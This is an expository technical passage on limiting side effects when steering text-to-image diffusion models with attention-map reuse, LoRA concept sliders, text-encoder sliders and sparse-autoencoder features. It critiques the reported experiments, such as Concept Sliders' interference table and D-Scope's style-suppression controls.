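For directions left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Repeating the measurement on different prompts gave correlations of 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecasts could still improve a lot. Among the tenth of side effects with the largest forecasts, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome.

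The size of a side effect depended mostly on the behaviour affected. Ranking behaviours by how easily other directions had changed them identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. All these results depend on the language model's scores, and human raters reproduced its ordering for only 4 of the 15 behaviours checked.

An image researcher could build the same kind of matrix by steering with a painter's direction at several strengths and recording hats, lighting and composition. Random directions of the same length would provide the noise floor. The forecast could help choose which attributes to examine first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace generating the pictures.

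## Holding other attributes fixed with attention maps, trained adapters and sparse features

Some methods try to prevent side effects by keeping every attribute except the target fixed while the model generates the image. They reuse attention maps from an earlier image, train a small adapter for the model, or edit one of the thousands of features that a separate network has found in the model's activations.

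### Reusing attention maps

Prompt-to-Prompt, the editing method of Hertz and colleagues, takes an original prompt, an edited prompt and one seed. Both prompts start from the same noise and go through the denoising steps side by side. In the cross-attention layers, the run for the edited prompt uses the attention weights M from the original run but the values V from its own words:

output = M(original) · V(edited)

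*A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that reusing the original picture's attention maps keeps its basic structure while the content comes from the new prompt. When Hertz and colleagues changed "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake", each location in the image gave "pumpkin" the same attention weight it had given "lemon". The cake kept its shape and position, and the lemons in the background turned into pumpkins.

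If the edited prompt adds words, the method reuses the maps for the words both prompts share and computes new maps only for the added words. Adding "children drawing of" to "a castle next to a river" should therefore change the style and leave the castle where it was. This is useful for comparing styles because it removes many of the layout differences that remain when two prompts share only a seed.

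However, fixing the attention map does not limit what a painter's name contributes. Suppose, for illustration, that in "a woman painted by Hals", 30% of the attention at a location on the woman's head goes to "Hals". After a swap to "Rembrandt", 30% of the attention at that location goes to "Rembrandt". If the value vector for "Rembrandt" encodes hats, the fixed map does not prevent one from appearing on her head. A name added as a new phrase is even less constrained, because its attention map is not fixed either.

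Reusing the maps can also block changes that the target attribute requires. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt and reused the maps at every step, the image still showed a bicycle. They therefore reused the original maps only until a cutoff step τ, after which the model used the edited prompt's own maps.

Their evidence concerns the shapes of objects, but the same problem should affect any style that changes shapes. A Cubist giraffe needs a broken outline, while the attention map for "giraffe" from an ordinary picture has an intact one. Keeping the maps fixed throughout might produce a normal giraffe in Cubist colours. If a painter's composition counts as part of the style, the method also suppresses that by design.

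The cutoff still works better than switching to the painter's prompt late, which may keep the layout but lose the style. In Prompt-to-Prompt, the new prompt's values act from the first step while the old prompt's attention maps preserve the layout. But no choice of τ separates the parts of the layout that belong to the style from the rest.

For photographs, Hertz and colleagues also turn the attention maps into a mask and restore everything outside it from the original. This works for an edit to one object, such as a cat, but a change of style affects the whole picture and leaves nothing outside the mask to restore.

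### Training a slider

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, build the protection into a small trained addition to the model. The addition uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + α·B·A

If W₀ is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers. With a rank of 4, B is 1,000 by 4 and A is 4 by 1,000, so training adjusts only 8,000 numbers. The user sets α when generating a picture. Raising α strengthens the edit, and a negative value reverses it, which is why the result is called a slider.

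Training needs only prompts. For age, there is a prompt c_t for what the slider should act on ("person"), a positive prompt c₊ ("old person"), a negative prompt c₋ ("young person") and a list P of attributes to preserve. The program adjusts A and B until the model's noise prediction for c_t, with the slider on, matches

ε(y, c_t) + η · Σ [ε(y, (c₊, p)) − ε(y, (c₋, p))]

where y is the noisy picture, η sets the strength, and the sum runs over every p in P. Each attribute appears in both the positive and the negative prompt. If P contains "male" and "female", the program subtracts "young man" from "old man" and "young woman" from "old woman".

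As with concept directions, including the same genders on both sides cancels most of any shift towards men that "old" would otherwise cause. This is a crossed design with the comparison built into the training target.

Gandikota and colleagues used 2,500 images to measure what they call interference, the share of pictures in which an age edit also changed the person's race or gender. The table also gives LPIPS, which measures how much the picture changed overall, and the rise in CLIP's score for the intended edit.

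| Method | Rise in CLIP score | LPIPS | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Slider | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Slider without preserved attributes | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Slider without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Adding the scores of two prompts | 3.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

Most of the protection comes from the list, since without it a slider changed race or gender about as often as the other methods did. The low-rank limit also helped, presumably because a small update has little room for changes that the edit doesn't need. But a small update could still include a change that consistently accompanies old age in the model, so the limit can't be expected to remove it.

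With 2,500 images, sampling error is at most about one percentage point, so chance doesn't explain these gaps. Measurement error is harder to rule out. Wrinkles and grey hair can change how a classifier or a person perceives someone's gender, so some of the 0.10 may not reflect real changes. Prompt-to-Prompt made by far the weakest edit but still changed race or gender in a third of the pictures, so preserving the layout evidently doesn't preserve these attributes. Its comparison with the sliders isn't quite even, though, because the sliders stayed off during the first denoising steps, which also helps preserve the original picture.

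The measure also favours the slider in another way, because race and gender are the kinds of attribute on its list. The fall in LPIPS from 0.17 to 0.06 suggests that other things changed less too, possibly because clothes and hair length partly depend on gender, so holding gender fixed also holds some of them fixed. LPIPS doesn't show which attributes changed less.

### Learning from pictures instead of words

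A slider can also learn from pairs of pictures, which avoids naming the concept. Gandikota and colleagues used pairs that differed only in eye size. They trained the adapter in one direction on the small-eyed pictures and in the other on the large-eyed ones. The slider increased eye area by 175%, close to the 184% in the training pairs, with an LPIPS of 0.06.

Two older methods, which learn a concept from a set of pictures without contrasting pairs, did worse. They increased eye area by only 97% and 81%, and their LPIPS was above 0.2. They also picked up other features of the training pictures, such as blonde hair and blue eyes.

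For a painter's style, each pair would show the same scene, including the same hats, with and without the painter's brushwork. An artist could make such pairs by hand. The method would then no longer depend on what the model associates with the painter's name, but the slider would represent the artist's idea of the style, which may differ from what the model learned. The slider would therefore work well for editing pictures but poorly for finding out what the model associates with "Rembrandt".

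### Training only the text encoder

Chiu, Fang and Chen (2025), in *Text Slider*, moved the adapter from the image network to the text encoder. Write τ(x) for the encoder's output for prompt x. The training target is

τ(c_t) + Σ [τ(c₊, q) − τ(c₋, q)]

where q runs over the attributes to preserve. Training minimises the squared distance between this target and the adapted encoder's output for c_t. The formula is nearly the same as before, but it contains text vectors instead of noise predictions, so the image network plays no part in training.

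Training the adapter on SDXL's encoders took about 9 minutes, compared with 54 for a Concept Slider and over 7 hours for the learned directions of Baumann and colleagues. The same adapter also worked without retraining in other models that share an encoder with SDXL, including Stable Diffusion 3 and a version of FLUX.1.

The evidence on side effects is mixed. In one study, 59 participants rated how well each method preserved the rest of the picture, on a scale from 1 to 5. Text Slider scored higher than Concept Sliders on SDXL (3.85 versus 3.01) but lower on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (3.54 versus 3.98). Chiu and colleagues also measured LPIPS, but they didn't count changes of race or gender, so their method has no figure comparable to the 0.10.

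Training in the text encoder is likely to leave some side effects, because its training target contains only text vectors. If the image network draws a cardigan whenever it receives a vector for "old", the cardigan never appears in that target. Concept Sliders do train on the image network, but their target includes any cardigan that "old" brings and "young" doesn't.

The published prompts show how much depends on their wording. GPT-4o wrote them. Nearly every slider for people preserves five racial groups and two genders, and some also preserve hair length or the setting. None of the lists includes clothing. The positive and negative prompts add differences of their own:

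- The positive prompt for age asks for a "wise expression" as well as wrinkles and grey hair.
- The positive prompt for a beard asks for a "masculine appearance", and the negative one for a "youthful look".

Adding "male" or "female" to both the positive and negative prompts can't cancel the effect of "masculine appearance", because that phrase occurs in only one of them. The beard slider may therefore make people look older and more masculine as well as bearded. A researcher could easily find these differences by reading the prompts and remove them before training. Similarly, a positive prompt that describes a painter's style as "dark, dignified, candlelit" would add a setting and a mood to whatever the painter's name contributes.

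### What still gets through

A preserved attribute can still change if the slider is strong enough. In *FouRA*, Borse, Kadambi and colleagues (2024) trained age and hair sliders for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the Concept Sliders objective. At high strength, the standard age slider changed the person's gender and the hair slider changed the structure of the face. Their own adapter, which works on the frequencies of the activations, avoided these changes in the examples they show. The evidence is a few pictures from a paper that proposes a rival method, so it shows that such changes can happen but not how often.

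A slider's off-target changes can depend on its strength, α. Training matches the noise prediction at one strength, but a user can raise α well beyond it. Because the network isn't linear, two effects that cancel at the trained strength may not cancel at three times that strength. A researcher who uses sliders should count off-target changes at every strength in the study.

Alekseenko, Gordeev and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, used Concept Sliders on SDXL to produce before-and-after pictures for training an image editor. The sliders could alter other attributes, so they ran an age and gender estimator on the pictures. They kept only pairs in which gender stayed the same and, for sliders other than age, the estimated age changed by no more than three years. This gave them 195,525 training examples.

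They also had to restrict the starting prompts. A prompt for the muscularity slider described a man of medium build, so that the first picture wouldn't already show a muscular man. The slider for tropical scenes worked poorly on average, and they used it only in scenes that suited the concept, such as forests.

Such a filter is a sensible way to clean training data, but it would distort a measurement of confounding. If a slider changes gender in 10% of pairs and the researcher discards those pairs, the rest will show no change of gender only because of the filter. A study of confounding needs the share of pairs that were rejected.

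Like the slider, the filter controls only for attributes that someone thought to include. Gandikota and colleagues report that their slider for delightful weather sometimes added festive decorations. Neither a list of races and genders nor a gender estimator would prevent this.

To keep Rembrandt's hats out of a style slider, a researcher would have to add "wearing a hat" and "bareheaded" to the list. The hats would largely cancel out, provided the model draws bareheaded people when a prompt combines that word with the painter's name. The slider would still add ruffs and dark interiors. Those could go on the list too, but each addition would double the number of prompt pairs, as in any crossed design. Gandikota and colleagues would like an automatic way to choose the list. One option is to search pictures from a first version of the slider for unexpected differences, using a method like that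 of Dunlap and colleagues.

### Splitting activations into sparse features

Sliders and difference-of-means directions both start from a contrast that the researcher wrote, and both mix together everything that the contrast contains. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations instead and tries to take the mixture apart. It is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged. An encoder turns each activation vector h into a long list of feature activations z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds h from the list:

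z = φ(W_enc·(h − b) + c), ĥ = W_dec·z + b

Here b and c are learned offsets, and φ sets most of the entries to zero. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ. Column i of W_dec is the direction that feature i contributes to the activations.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 of these autoencoders on two diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. Each activation vector had 1,152 numbers, and each autoencoder had 18,432 features. In one design, only the 64 most active features could be nonzero at a time. Limiting the autoencoder to so few features per activation is meant to make each feature represent one recognisable thing, such as a hat or thick paint.

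Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has a separate feature for the concept a researcher is looking for. One autoencoder reproduced 99.97% of the variation in the activations while using only 1.5% of its features.

### Choosing a feature for a style

The features have no names, so the researcher has to find the one for a style, and prompts come back in at this point. Xu and colleagues generated pictures of eight kinds of subject, including cats, trees and people, in ten styles. For each style they gave every feature a score:

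score_i = a_i(style) / Σ_j a_j(style) − a_i(rest) / Σ_j a_j(rest)

The term a_i(style) is feature i's average activation over pictures in that style, and a_i(rest) is its average over the other nine styles. Dividing by the sum over all features turns each into a share of the total activation. The method picks the feature with the highest score.

Suppose the total is 100 for every style (these numbers are invented). Every style has the same subjects, so a feature for cats averages 4 both in Van Gogh's style and in the others, and it scores zero. A feature that averages 6 in Van Gogh's style and 1 elsewhere scores 0.05.

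As with concept directions, anything that the style adds to every subject stays in the comparison, so a hat feature could score highest for Rembrandt. But unlike a single direction, sparse features may represent hats and brushwork separately, so the researcher can look further down the ranking for the brushwork feature.

Xu and colleagues also collect, from 64 different pictures, the image patches that activate each feature most strongly. If the patches for a supposed style feature all showed hats, the mislabeling would be easy to catch. However, the patches only show what activates a feature, not what changes when someone edits it.

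### Suppressing a style with the right feature and the wrong one

To test the effect of the chosen features, Xu and colleagues used them to suppress styles. Wherever a feature's activation exceeds a threshold, the method multiplies it by −a_i(style), where a_i(style) is the feature's average activation for the style. If that average is 0.5, an activation of 2 becomes −1. The method then adds only the resulting change to h, which preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

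Each picture had three versions with the same prompt, starting noise and settings. One had no edit, one had the edit for its own style, and one had the edit for a different style, with that style's feature, threshold and multiplier. Each style had 40 pictures, from eight subjects and five seeds. A classifier then labeled the style of each picture, and the suppression score is the share of pictures that no longer received the original style's label.

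| Style | SANA-Sprint: own feature | SANA-Sprint: other style's feature | Nitro: own feature | Nitro: other style's feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blossom Season | 70.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Comic Etch | 12.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Mosaic | 100.0% | 7.5% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| Neon Lines | 2.5% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Pencil Drawing | 100.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 0.0% |
| Pop Art | 5.0% | 2.5% | 92.5% | 2.5% |
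| Red Blue Ink | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ukiyo-e | 75.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Van Gogh | 100.0% | 0.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% |
| Watercolour | 67.5% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 3.5% | 44.0% | 1.2% |

The control shows that suppression depends on which feature the method edits. If any edit of this kind damaged the picture enough to confuse the classifier, editing another style's feature would also have suppressed the target style. This happened in some of the other autoencoders. One for SANA-Sprint had a suppression score of 89.0%, much higher than 53.8%, but editing the wrong feature also scored 49.5%, and the classifier recognised the styles that the edit should have left alone only 52.6% of the time. The suppression score alone would have made this edit, the most destructive one, look like one of the best.

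The control is easier to pass than it first appears. For all ten styles in both models, the scores for the wrong feature equal the classifier's error rates on the unedited pictures, so the wrong edit had no measurable effect. This is probably because of the threshold. The method chose each feature for being active mainly in its own style, so in another style it may rarely exceed the threshold, and below the threshold the edit does nothing. A harder control would change the activations by the same amount as the correct edit, but along another feature's direction, whether or not that feature was active. That would test whether the particular direction matters or whether any change of that size would remove the style.

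The averages are also somewhat optimistic, because Xu and colleagues chose which autoencoder to report using the same pictures that supply the results. They tried 15 autoencoders per model and picked the one with the most suppression among those that kept at least 90% accuracy on other styles and on the objects. The next best qualifying autoencoder reached only 38.0% for SANA-Sprint, but 41.5% for Nitro.

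In some examples, the brushwork or mosaic pattern was still visible after the classifier had switched to another style, so a changed label doesn't mean that the style is gone. The object check covers only the category, so a cat that loses or gains a hat still counts as preserved. The experiment shows that some single features strongly and specifically affect a style label, but it doesn't establish whether the Van Gogh feature represents his brushwork, his palette or his usual motifs.

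### Adding a concept with one feature

Xu and colleagues also tested the opposite operation, using 1,000 edits such as making a dress red. They chose the feature whose patches best matched a text description, then added its direction inside a mask around the object. Matching "red dress" directly can select a feature for dresses, so they first subtracted the text vector for "dress" to put more weight on "red", the same idea as a minimal pair. The subtraction raised the average effect on the target in all 45 comparisons.

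Choosing a feature more carefully by what activates it did not reliably limit what its direction changed elsewhere in the picture. Change outside the mask fell for 14 of 15 autoencoders on Nitro but rose for all 15 on SANA, the model from which SANA-Sprint derives.

Two reference methods help put the size of these changes in context. The effect is how much better the target region matches the description, multiplied by 1,000.

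| Method on SANA-Sprint | Effect on the target | LPIPS outside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt, same noise | 37.9 | 0.393 |
| Activation difference between the two prompts, inside the mask | 38.8 | 0.147 |
| Single feature with the strongest effect, inside the mask | 33.4 | 0.166 |

Both masked edits changed the surroundings far less than a new prompt did. But the plain activation difference beat the single feature on both measures, so a sparse feature isn't necessarily cleaner than a difference between two prompts. The activation difference had an advantage, though, because it came from the same picture the edit was supposed to imitate. The researchers picked the strength that gave the largest effect in each case for all the masked edits, which makes the effects look larger than they would at a fixed strength.

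A mask helps little with a painter's style because the style covers the whole picture. Examining features separately might help. A researcher could generate people with and without hats, each in the styles of Rembrandt and several other painters, and look for features that respond to Rembrandt's style whether or not the person wears a hat. Suppressing those features one at a time and counting hats after each edit would show whether any of them changes the brushwork without changing what people wear.
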